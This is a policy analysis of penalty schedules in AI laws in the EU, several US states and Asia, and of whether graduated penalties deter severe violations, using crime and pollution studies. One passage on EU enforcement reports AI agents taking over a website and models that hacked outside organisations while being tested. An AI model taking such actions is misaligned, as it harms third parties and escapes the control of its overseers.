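Article 75c covers two groups of AI systems. The first is systems whose provider and general-purpose model developer are the same company or belong to the same corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot. The second is AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among the services affected. The first group has exceptions, including AI in critical infrastructure, in products under EU safety law, and in certain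 systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. National authorities supervise these exceptions, as well as outside deployers, such as a retailer that uses a developer's chatbot to answer customers.

For one-off fines, Article 75c uses the three tiers of Article 99 but makes the middle tier a catch-all, so a wider range of violations shares the same maximum. That tier's 3% cap applies to a breach of any other provision of the Act, to disobeying the AI Office's decisions and to breaking a commitment that the AI Office has made binding.

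The daily charge can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The drafting is clumsy, but "average daily" has to apply to turnover as well as income, since 5% of annual turnover per day would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days. The AI Office can use the charge to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal demand for information, correct a violation or keep a binding commitment.

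A company with a turnover of €20 billion takes in about €54.8 million a day, so the maximum charge is about €2.7 million a day. The total reaches 1% of annual turnover after 73 days, 3% after 219 days and 7% after 511 days. These periods are the same for every company because both the charge and the caps are shares of turnover. The company in this example would pay €600 million for 219 days of disobedience, the same as the largest one-off fine in the middle tier.

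This solves the problem Bentham identified when he asked what deters a thief from taking the remaining five shillings. A company that has ignored an order for 100 days still saves €2.7 million by obeying a day sooner. But the charge rises with how long the company disobeys, not with how dangerous the violation is. The maximum is the same for a company that withholds some files and for one that keeps a dangerous system on the market. The AI Office can set a lower rate for withholding files, since the payments have to be proportionate, but it cannot go above 5% for the dangerous system. If that system earns the company more than €2.7 million a day, the charge alone won't make the company withdraw it.

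Model developers probably don't face daily charges under Article 101, because its first paragraph authorises only fines. The term "periodic penalty payment" appears in the article's sentence about setting amounts and in the rules on time limits in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). But neither passage grants the power to charge by the day, sets a rate or identifies which orders the charge would enforce. The EU wrote all three into Article 75c in July 2026 but left Article 101 unchanged.

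The AI Office can therefore charge a developer for each day it ignores an order about its chatbot. If the developer ignores a measure concerning the model inside the chatbot, the Commission can impose a fine and increase it for a long delay, but only up to the 3% cap. Once the delay is long enough to justify the maximum, further delay does not increase the fine.

### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

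For a severe violation, the Commission may have a stronger measure than a fine. In September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission can demand changes to reduce a model's risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the strongest measure in the Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly in connection with specific incidents.

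Such an order can cost far more than the largest fine. Suppose the developer with a turnover of €20 billion earns €4 billion a year in the EU from one model, or about €11 million a day. After 55 days off the market, it would have lost about €600 million in revenue, as much as the maximum fine. The loss has no upper limit, and if the Commission withdraws models only in extreme cases, a developer has a strong reason to keep its violations from becoming extreme. For model developers, this probably creates more marginal deterrence than any difference between fines.

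However, the cost of a withdrawal depends on how well a model sells in Europe, not on how dangerous it is, so a developer with few European customers would lose little. The same fines also enforce the order, since ignoring it falls under the 3% cap. If half of the example developer's €4 billion is profit, it would earn €2 billion by defying the order for a year and pay at most €600 million for that violation.

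The Commission can also respond faster to a dangerous violation. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missing safeguard could meet that test, but a late document rarely would. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

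### Can regulators grade fines below the cap?

Defenders of the Act can answer that the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum fine. Under Article 101, it could fine the company with a turnover of €20 billion just €1 million for a late document and €500 million for ignoring a systemic risk, a difference of €499 million. A law with two low tiers might allow fines of €200 million and €400 million, a difference of only €200 million, so a single tier with a wide range can create more marginal deterrence than several narrow ones.

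The law also gives the Commission reason to scale fines to the severity of the violation. Fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase them. The court would be unlikely to uphold a €600 million fine for one late document. Article 101 sets a single cap, but it doesn't require the same fine for every violation.

This defence is legally sound but has two weaknesses. If two violations both deserve fines above €600 million, the cap makes their fines equal. The more immediate weakness is that developers need to predict how the Commission will use its discretion, and they have little information to base a prediction on. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets out starting amounts, bands of severity or a formula. EU data protection authorities, by contrast, have published guidelines for calculating fines, which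 start from the seriousness of the violation.

A developer can be fairly confident that a missing safeguard would bring a larger fine than an incomplete document, but it cannot know whether the difference would be €20 million or €500 million. A cautious company may plan for the higher figure, while one racing a competitor to release a model may convince itself to expect the lower one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

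Past decisions could supply the missing information, but the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on models only took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mills dates the letters to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies.

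Several incidents soon led the AI Office to ask more specific questions. In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about AI agents that took over a German website. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying there had been "many losses of control recently". In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had hacked outside organisations. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model that gained access to three other organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

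By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. It could do so in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, neither company had been fined, so developers could not learn from their cases how much a serious violation costs.

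The two cases may also show whether the Act covers the most serious incidents so far. It exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke out. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, while Bloomberg's sources believe the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer could be fined up to 3% of turnover for filing incomplete documents about a released model, but would face no fine under the Act if its model hacked other organisations during a test. That would be worse than a flat schedule of fines, because the less harmful violation would carry the higher penalty.

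Expected penalties also depend on how many violations the AI Office can discover. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test models. Bond and Hagerty's model suggests that such information can be a better investment than more investigators.

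The amended Act also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But it doesn't specify the number of posts, and it leaves funding to the ordinary budget procedure. For systems covered by Article 75c, the AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

Companies can still face fines if enforcement starts slowly, because the Commission has five years to fine a model developer. If a violation continues, the five years begin when it ends. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the period, but the total can't exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. Rijo describes a draft regulation, which the Commission planned to adopt by the end of 2026, with similar rules for the systems under Article 75c.

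### Penalties set by member states

National authorities oversee most deployers and the systems outside the AI Office's remit, so deterrence in those cases depends on national law. Article 99 requires each member state to set its own penalty rules within the EU's caps and notify the Commission of them. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly named their single contact point for enforcing the Act to the Commission, although the deadline was August 2025. A country can pass penalty rules without naming a contact point, so this figure doesn't show how many countries have passed them, but it suggests that many deployers had no active regulator to worry about.

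Member states can differ in how steeply their fines rise with severity. They can use warnings and other non-monetary measures for minor violations, which leaves more room to increase fines for worse ones. They also decide how far to fine public bodies. In a country that exempts them, a welfare office would pay no fine whether it kept poor records or used a faulty AI system that wrongly cut off thousands of people. Each member state has to report its fines to the Commission every year.

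## Do AI laws in the United States and other countries punish severe violations more?

In California, New York and Illinois, a severe violation can bring a larger fine than a minor one, but only because the statutes require courts to consider severity when they set the amount. None of the three states sets a higher maximum fine for more dangerous violations. New York and Illinois triple the maximum for a company that has violated the law before, so a trivial second violation has a higher maximum than a grave first one. California's legislature drafted a schedule in which the maximum rose with the danger, but dropped it within two months.

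### The caps in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework (the document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks). The fine must depend on the severity of the violation. Smaller developers must also report serious incidents, but the section sets no fine for those that don't.

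New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, penalizes the same four violations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again bases the amount on severity. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same caps and adds a fifth violation, failing to arrange an independent audit. It mentions severity only in the sentence about first violations. A court would probably consider severity for later ones too, but under this wording the attorney general could seek $3 million for a trivial later violation.

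Suppose a developer's first violation is releasing a model without the protections against bioweapons that its framework promises. The fine can't exceed $1 million in any of the three states. If the developer later publishes a required document one day late, the cap for that second violation is $3 million in New York and Illinois. A New York court has to consider severity, so it would be unlikely to impose a fine close to $3 million for the late document, but it couldn't impose more than $1 million for the missing protections, however dangerous the release was.

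The caps also mean that the fines for two first violations can never differ by more than $1 million. In the example at the start of this report, leaving out a safeguard was worth $3 million more to the company than filing an incomplete report, so no fines these laws allow for a first violation would have changed its choice. When Illinois's governor signed the bill, Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce it, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

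### Should a repeat violation cost more?

Economists have two main arguments for escalation, meaning higher penalties for repeat violations. One comes from Stigler, who thought a first offence might be close to an accident and unlikely to recur, which would make a heavy punishment wasteful. A second offence suggests that the offender is careless or determined. This argument is fairly strong for AI developers in the first years of a law, when some will misread duties that no court has interpreted.

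The second argument, which Polinsky and Shavell discuss, applies when fines are too low to deter. With escalation, a company caught today pays its fine and also faces a higher one if it is caught again. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be fined again, the increase from $1 million to $3 million adds $1 million to the expected cost of being caught the first time. But this added cost is the same whether the first violation is minor or severe, so it gives the developer no extra reason to choose the minor one.

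A company's record can also depend more on its size than on how careful it is. If every release has a 5% chance of a late safety report, a developer that releases 20 models will have one late report on average, while an equally careful developer that releases two will average 0.1. And if $3 million is the largest penalty that a legislature will accept, reserving it for repeat violations rules it out for a first violation, even if people die.

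Escalation conflicts with marginal deterrence most directly when a company expects to commit more than one violation. Suppose the cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a second, and courts fine a minor violation at 10% of the cap and a severe one at the full cap. A company that commits the minor violation first pays $100,000 and then $3 million. If it commits the severe one first, it pays $1 million and then $300,000, so it has a $1.8 million incentive to start with the severe violation.

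The same schedule gives repeat offenders more reason than first offenders to choose a minor violation over a severe one, because their fines for the two differ by $2.7 million rather than $900,000. This depends on courts spreading fines across the full range up to the higher cap. If courts instead add a fixed surcharge for every repeat violation, the difference stays at $900,000, or shrinks once the fine for the severe violation reaches the cap.

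The penalty sections in New York and Illinois don't define a "subsequent" violation. If an attorney general sues over five violations at once, the total could reach $13 million if the last four count as subsequent, but only $5 million if a court must first have ruled on an earlier violation. Under the second reading, a company caught all at once would face a lower maximum penalty than one caught in stages.

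### SB 1047 and its penalties for harm

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the vetoed bill would have capped fines for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations at 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

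These fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), legislators added this restriction and removed criminal penalties, apparently in response to the technology industry. A developer that published its safety protocol late would have paid no civil penalty, while one whose violation injured someone could have paid $10 million or more.

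That is a large difference, but it applied only if harm had happened or was imminent. A developer that skipped its risk assessment without causing harm or coming close to it would have paid no fine, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance. Above the threshold, the maximum fine again did not rise with the harm. It was the same for minor property damage and a catastrophe, and rose with the cost of training the model instead. The bill also allowed courts to award damages, which would have grown with the harm.

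In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. He did not object to the size of the penalties, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He then appointed a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53.

### How SB 53 lost its tiers

When SB 53 reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, its penalty clause left the amounts blank. The committee's analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), called the enforcement provisions vague and set out amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted. The amendments sorted violations by whether the developer acted knowingly and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The law that California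 adopted that autumn applies the same penalty cap to all violations.

| Violation | Cap in July 2025 | Cap in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no serious danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, serious danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, serious danger, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

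Under the July schedule, danger and the developer's knowledge of the violation each independently multiplied the penalty cap by ten. A company deliberately choosing between a harmless violation and a dangerous one would have faced a cap of $100,000 for the first and $1 million for the second. The cap could rise further, to $10 million, only if the developer had already committed a knowing and dangerous violation, so a late document could never have triggered that increase.

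In the lowest tier, a developer had 30 days after the attorney general notified it to correct its first violation without paying a penalty. Publishing a missing document counted as a correction even after the legal deadline. This could have encouraged developers to wait for a notice before publishing, but a developer that knew it was late fell into the $100,000 tier, where it had no right to avoid the penalty this way.

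By September the bill no longer had penalty tiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists about a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't mention the removal of the lower tiers. In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener tells members only that the bill now has "a penalty of $1 million per violation". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, says the amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

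The maximum fine fell tenfold, as San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports, but only for developers that repeatedly and knowingly create serious danger. The cap for a first violation of that kind stayed at $1 million, while the cap for an unknowing, harmless violation rose a hundredfold. The schedule became flat because the lower caps rose and the top one fell.

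A court can still follow most of the July schedule when it sets fines. Under the final law, it could fine a developer $10,000 for an innocent late report and $1 million for a knowing and dangerous violation. But developers can no longer find these differences in the statute, and a repeat of the most serious violation can't carry a larger fine than the first.

The September amendments also narrowed the set of incidents that developers must report. The July text required a report if losing control of a model caused death, injury or property damage. The final law requires one only for death or injury, unless the incident falls into another category, such as a catastrophe with more than $1 billion in damage. A developer may therefore face no fine for failing to report that it lost control of a model that destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, even though it could be fined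 up to $1 million for submitting a routine risk summary late.

New York also lowered its caps, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act as first passed allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, based on severity, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The cap for later violations is still three times the cap for a first, but courts have a tenth of the original range for distinguishing minor violations from severe ones.

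### The incentive to write vague frameworks

All three states penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, but they leave most of the framework's content to the developer. Suppose one developer promises to run a particular bioweapons test before every release and to hold back any model that scores above 20%, while another promises to assess risks "using appropriate methods". The first clearly breaks its framework if it releases a model that scores 21%, but the second can argue that it kept its promise even if it releases one that scores 60%.

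The law then punishes a slight breach by the stricter company but may not punish much more dangerous conduct by the other. This gives the stricter company a reason to delete its 20% limit. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex already depends on the wording of OpenAI's framework.

SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring developers to write their safety protocols objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developers had followed them. The July version of SB 53 required "specific detail", including the thresholds at which a model would count as dangerous and what the developer would do at each one. The final law requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" a list of topics, including thresholds. A developer would break the law if its framework skipped a topic, but might not if it covered every topic loosely.

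Audits could expose loose wording in safety protocols. Under the July text, auditors would have checked each large developer every year from 2030 and reported any part of its protocol that was too unclear to judge compliance. Legislators removed the audits in September. Illinois has adopted annual audits from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

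The Illinois law doesn't specifically require auditors to identify vague promises, although an auditor who can't tell whether a developer complied would presumably have to say so. The developer can be fined for not having an audit, but not just for receiving an unfavourable one. An unfavourable audit would instead affect the developer through publicity and by giving the attorney general evidence.

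Rules against false statements also limit what a developer can gain from a vague framework. In California and Illinois, a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. Even if its framework is vague, a developer risks a penalty if it tells customers that every model passes strict bioweapons tests when it runs none. Both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and California added this exemption in September 2025. The rules also don't help when a developer's public statements are as vague as its framework, because a claim to take safety seriously is hard to prove false.

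Developers do have some reason to keep their frameworks specific. California and Illinois require them to publish and justify any important change within 30 days, so a company can't quietly delete a numerical limit. This rule does more to protect existing commitments than to encourage new ones.

### Counting by day, model or user

A flat cap per violation can still produce a graduated total if serious misconduct counts as many violations. Suppose a developer releases three models without a safeguard that its framework requires and leaves them on the market for 100 days. California's cap is $1 million if a court counts one violation, $3 million if it counts each model, and $300 million if it counts each model on each day. The state's penalty section sets the cap "per violation" without defining the unit, so a developer can't be sure which of these totals it risks.

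Other statutes define how to count violations. 42 U.S.C. § 17304, which penalizes manipulation of wholesale oil markets, also caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The maximum is therefore $10 million for a supplier that stops after ten days and $100 million for one that continues for 100 days. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a federal bill with daily penalties for AI violations.

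Counting penalties by the day gives a company a reason to stop a violation early, but it can make the maximum penalty higher for a minor violation than for a severe one. At $1 million a day, a developer could be fined up to $100 million for filing a form 100 days late, but only up to $1 million for releasing a dangerous model and withdrawing it within a day. Illinois avoids this for one filing, a statement of a large developer's ownership and contact details, by setting the penalty at $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file it. The total would take more than two and a half years to reach $1 million.

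When a law sets fines per person, the maximum fine grows with the number of people affected. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0051* (2025), a bill on children's data, proposed fines of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones. The maximum fine for a negligent violation would be $2.5 million if it affected 1,000 children and $250 million if it affected 100,000. This method suits a hiring tool or a chatbot that gives many people bad advice. It would work poorly for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address if the law counted users instead of victims, because a single user could cause a catastrophe, and helping that person make a weapon would count as one violation.

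Counting violations by model is simpler but cruder. A developer that neglects five models has more violations than a developer that neglects one, but a single widely used model may be more dangerous than several obscure ones.

### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers deployers as well as developers. It bans a short list of practices, including AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and a company that corrects the violation in that time pays nothing. The fine for an uncorrected violation depends on whether it could have been corrected.

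| Violation in Texas | Lowest fine | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Curable | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Uncurable | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Continuing, per day | $2,000 | $40,000 |

Texas sets minimum fines as well as maximums, and the ranges for curable and uncurable violations don't overlap, so the fine for an uncurable violation is at least $68,000 higher whatever the court thinks of it. Bentham preferred this kind of guaranteed difference to an uncertain hope of mercy. The fines are small for a large company, but they could influence a small deployer.

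Basing penalties on whether a company can correct a violation gives companies a reason to avoid harm they can't undo, but it is only a rough measure of how bad the violation was. A biased hiring tool that rejected thousands of people might count as curable if the employer can fix the software and reconsider the applicants, while a single harmful incident that is already over might not. The act also relies heavily on intent, so a company that discriminates through carelessness may not violate it.

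Colorado's duties for deployers of automated decision systems begin in January 2027. The state's original AI act of 2024 relied on Colorado's consumer protection law, which allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer or transaction separately. If courts apply that rule to the new duties, a lender that fails to explain its decision to one rejected applicant could be fined up to $20,000, and a lender that fails to do so for 1,000 could be fined up to $20 million. The maximum fine would depend on the number of applicants and not on what each of them lost, so it would be the same for a missing explanation about a small loan as for one about a mortgage.

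### South Korea, China and the bills in Congress

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a very low maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that ignores an order about a dangerous system therefore faces the same maximum as one that leaves out a notice. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

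China sets higher fines for violations with worse consequences. Its 2023 rules on generative AI refer violations to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended penalties took effect in January 2026. A company that neglects its network security duties ordinarily faces a fine of at most 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). The fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the neglect has serious consequences, such as a massive data leak, and to between 2 million and 10 million yuan if critical infrastructure loses its main functions. These penalties increase much more steeply with severity than those in any of the American state laws. But like SB 1047, the Chinese law is lenient towards a company that takes a serious risk that causes no serious harm.

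The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, had not become law by early December 2026. The text from Rep. Trahan's office distinguishes an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a catastrophic risk in general and provides for licensed organisations to verify developers' work. A revised version would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. As in the EU, the threat of an order blocking a model could deter severe violations more than fines do.

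### Enforcement so far

No court appears to have imposed a fine under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, and the Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI had not led to a public lawsuit in that time. Developers therefore don't know whether a California court would treat $1 million as the normal fine for a serious violation or reserve it for a catastrophe.

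New York and Illinois can't fine anyone under their new laws until January 2027. In Illinois, the duty to write and follow a framework begins in January 2028, as do the audits. During 2027, a developer there can be fined for a late incident report, a false statement or a missing ownership form, but not for leaving out a safeguard it promised in its framework.

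## Do people and companies respond to graduated penalties?

AI laws have produced too few penalties to study, so the evidence has to come from other offenders, mainly American criminals and polluting factories. Studies of criminals give weak and disputed support to the idea that steeper penalties make crimes less severe. Studies of factories show more clearly that companies respond to enforcement, but they examine escalating penalties for repeat violations and targeted inspections, not whether a company chose a less harmful violation.

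### Steeper sentences and milder crimes

The most direct test is in the 2017 version of *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, by the economists Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo. They used data on 7,963 inmates from a 2004 survey of American prisons and ranked each inmate's crime on the 43-level scale in the federal sentencing guidelines. Marijuana trafficking is at level 13, unarmed robbery at 21 and first-degree murder at 43. For each state, they estimated how much longer sentences became with each level. The average increase was 2.1% per level, so a crime ten levels higher brought a sentence about 23% longer, but sentences rose much more steeply in some states than in others.

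If marginal deterrence works, inmates in states with steeper penalty schedules should have committed less serious crimes. Among the steeper half of states, a schedule one standard deviation steeper was associated with an average offence level 8.6% lower, equivalent to a drop from level 20 to about level 18. The researchers found no significant relationship among the flatter half.

This test uses the right variable, the slope of the schedule, but it can't show that the slope caused the difference. Each half contains only about 20 states, and those states differ in many other ways. The sample also excludes anyone serving a life or death sentence. If states with steeper schedules give life sentences to more of their worst offenders, the remaining crimes will look milder even if nobody behaved differently. Long sentences could also bias the sample in the opposite direction, because they keep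 serious offenders in prison until a survey reaches them. The arrests span 50 years, but the average year of arrest is 1999, so the study can hardly follow offenders' behaviour as states changed their schedules.

The 2019 journal version of *Marginal Deterrence at Work* omits this test and concludes only that American states set penalties much as the theory recommends. It also notes that states with high crime rates in the late 1990s later punished the worst crimes more harshly, and the mildest more leniently, than other states did. Violent crime fell faster in those states, but unusually high crime rates often fall anyway.

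### A flat penalty for the third strike

California's 1994 "three strikes" law came close to being an experiment on graduated penalties. After two convictions for serious or violent felonies, any further felony brought 25 years to life in prison, or three times the normal sentence if that was longer. A theft could therefore bring the same sentence as a robbery until 2012, when voters ended these sentences for non-violent felonies.

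The law raised the penalty for every felony these people might commit, which is ordinary deterrence, and it also removed most of the difference in penalties between minor and severe felonies. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, tried to measure the two effects separately. Using arrest records from Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego, she compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, which she believed gave them different numbers of strikes. She checked how the difference between them changed after the law took effect.

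People facing a second strike became about 20% less likely to reoffend, and people facing a third became 28% less likely. But among those who reoffended while facing a third strike, the crime was 9 percentage points more likely to be violent. Robbery became more common and burglary less common. This fits the theory well, because both are ways of taking property and counted as strikes, but robbery involves force.

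These estimates still imply that the law reduced violent crime overall, by 53,000 crimes a year. Iyengar calculates that it prevented 74,000 a year by discouraging people from offending at all, and added 21,000 by making the remaining crimes more severe.

The violent share of crime could also have risen without anyone switching crimes. Suppose 30 of 100 reoffenders commit violent crimes and the other 70 commit non-violent ones. If the law deters 23 of the 70 and has no effect on the violent offenders, the violent share rises from 30% to 39%. Iyengar acknowledges that she can't fully separate this explanation from switching, but she offers some evidence of switching, including a rise in rapes committed along with a burglary or theft.

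Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review that reanalyses the data behind several studies, found a more basic problem. Only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, but Iyengar assumed that a theft committed after a burglary would count too. She therefore treated a burglar who later stole as having two strikes and a thief who later burgled as having one, when both had one strike and faced the same sentence for their next crime. Iyengar does report that sentences rose far more for the people she placed in the third-strike group, probably because some of them had two serious convictions. But the order of their crimes, which was meant to make the comparison fair, did not determine the penalty they faced.

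Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people with two strikes to people who had been tried for two offences that count as strikes but convicted of a lesser crime in one of the trials. The first group was arrested about 15% less often after release. This comparison measures deterrence in general, but it doesn't show whether the remaining crimes became more severe.

Open Philanthropy divided the arrests by type of crime and found the effect almost entirely in drug offences. Drug arrests were 31% lower among people with two strikes, while arrests for the major crimes in the FBI's standard statistics were only 0.3% lower. The people with two strikes also had fewer earlier arrests, so they may already have been less inclined to offend. If the law did reduce drug crime and leave serious crime unchanged, the violent share of crime would have risen without any offender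 moving to a worse crime. This possibility makes Iyengar's result weaker evidence of marginal deterrence.

### Did three-strikes laws lead to murders?

Twenty-four states adopted three-strikes laws between 1993 and 1995. A robber who already faces decades in prison under such a law has less to lose by killing a witness, like the burglars in Bentham's example. In *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, Marvell and Moody (2001) compared homicide rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that the laws raised homicides by 10–12% in the short run and 23–29% in the long run.

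This is a better test of marginal deterrence than a study of total crime. The laws raised the penalties for lesser crimes and probably left the penalty for murder unchanged, so ordinary deterrence would not predict more murders. The effect also requires very few offenders to change their behaviour. There are about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so if one in a thousand of those other crimes became a murder, murders would rise by about 17%.

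Marvell and Moody discuss Shavell's objection that equal penalties can still discourage the worse crime if police solve it more often. In 1997, police solved about 66% of murders but 26% of reported robberies, and nearly half of robberies went unreported. A robber who kills is therefore usually more likely to go to prison. Marvell and Moody reply that killing the witness may still lower the risk in a few cases, such as when the victim knows the robber, and that a few cases would be enough.

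It is harder to explain why the increase appears in almost all 24 states, even though most of them rarely used their laws. In 2004, only Georgia came close to California's rate of imprisonment under such a law. If fear of a third strike caused the killings, murder should have risen most where that fear was most justified. But Marvell and Moody found little relationship between the details of a state's law and its estimated effect. They suggest that criminals may fear a law even if courts seldom apply it. The states may also have had something else in common in the mid-1990s, although the researchers checked for earlier differences in crime trends.

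Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2002), in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*, repeated the analysis with city data and, according to UPI (2002), reached the same result. Their later paper, *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, covers 188 cities from 1980 to 2000 and again links the laws to higher homicide rates. These studies show that the pattern doesn't depend on using state totals. But they cover the same laws in the same period, so they can't rule out another cause that the states shared.

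Data on individual offenders in California are inconclusive. Iyengar found that reoffenders became less likely to commit murder, and suggested that the death penalty still deterred them. In Helland and Tabarrok's data, people with two strikes were arrested for murder several times as often as the comparison group, but murder is so rare that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Extra punishment for using a gun

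Many states add prison time if the offender used a gun, which widens the gap between the penalties for armed and unarmed robbery. In a 2012 study, the economist Abrams found that gun robberies fell by about 18% within three years of such a law. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the study, it repeated the analysis with 3,522 police agencies instead of about 500 and handled missing records differently. The drop disappeared, and more of the statistically significant results showed an increase than a decrease. Even the original result would not have been enough to show marginal deterrence, because gun robberies can fall either when robbers leave their guns at home or when people stop robbing.

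These effects may be so hard to find partly because offenders discount a punishment that is unlikely or years away. Open Philanthropy concludes that there is little convincing evidence that longer sentences deter crime in the United States today. Quick and predictable penalties have sometimes worked better. In Hawaii, a programme that briefly jailed people on probation after every violation reduced failed drug tests from 46% to 13%. Versions in four other states did much less, lowering the share of people rearrested only from 44% to 40%.

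### Escalating penalties for air pollution

American air pollution rules provide better evidence on companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate a factory with repeated or serious violations a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much pollution this escalation prevents.

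A hypothetical example shows why escalating penalties can work. A factory has just been fined for a leak, and repairing the faulty equipment would cost $20,000. Without the repair, there is a 50% chance of another violation next year.

| | Flat fines | Escalating fines |
|---|---|---|
| First fine | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Second fine | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected fine avoided by repairing | $15,000 | $25,000 |
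| Factory's choice | no repair | repair |
| Average total fines | $45,000 | $10,000 |

When the factory decides whether to repair, it already owes the first fine, so only the second affects the decision. Moving money from the first fine to the second prevents more pollution and reduces what the factory pays in fines.

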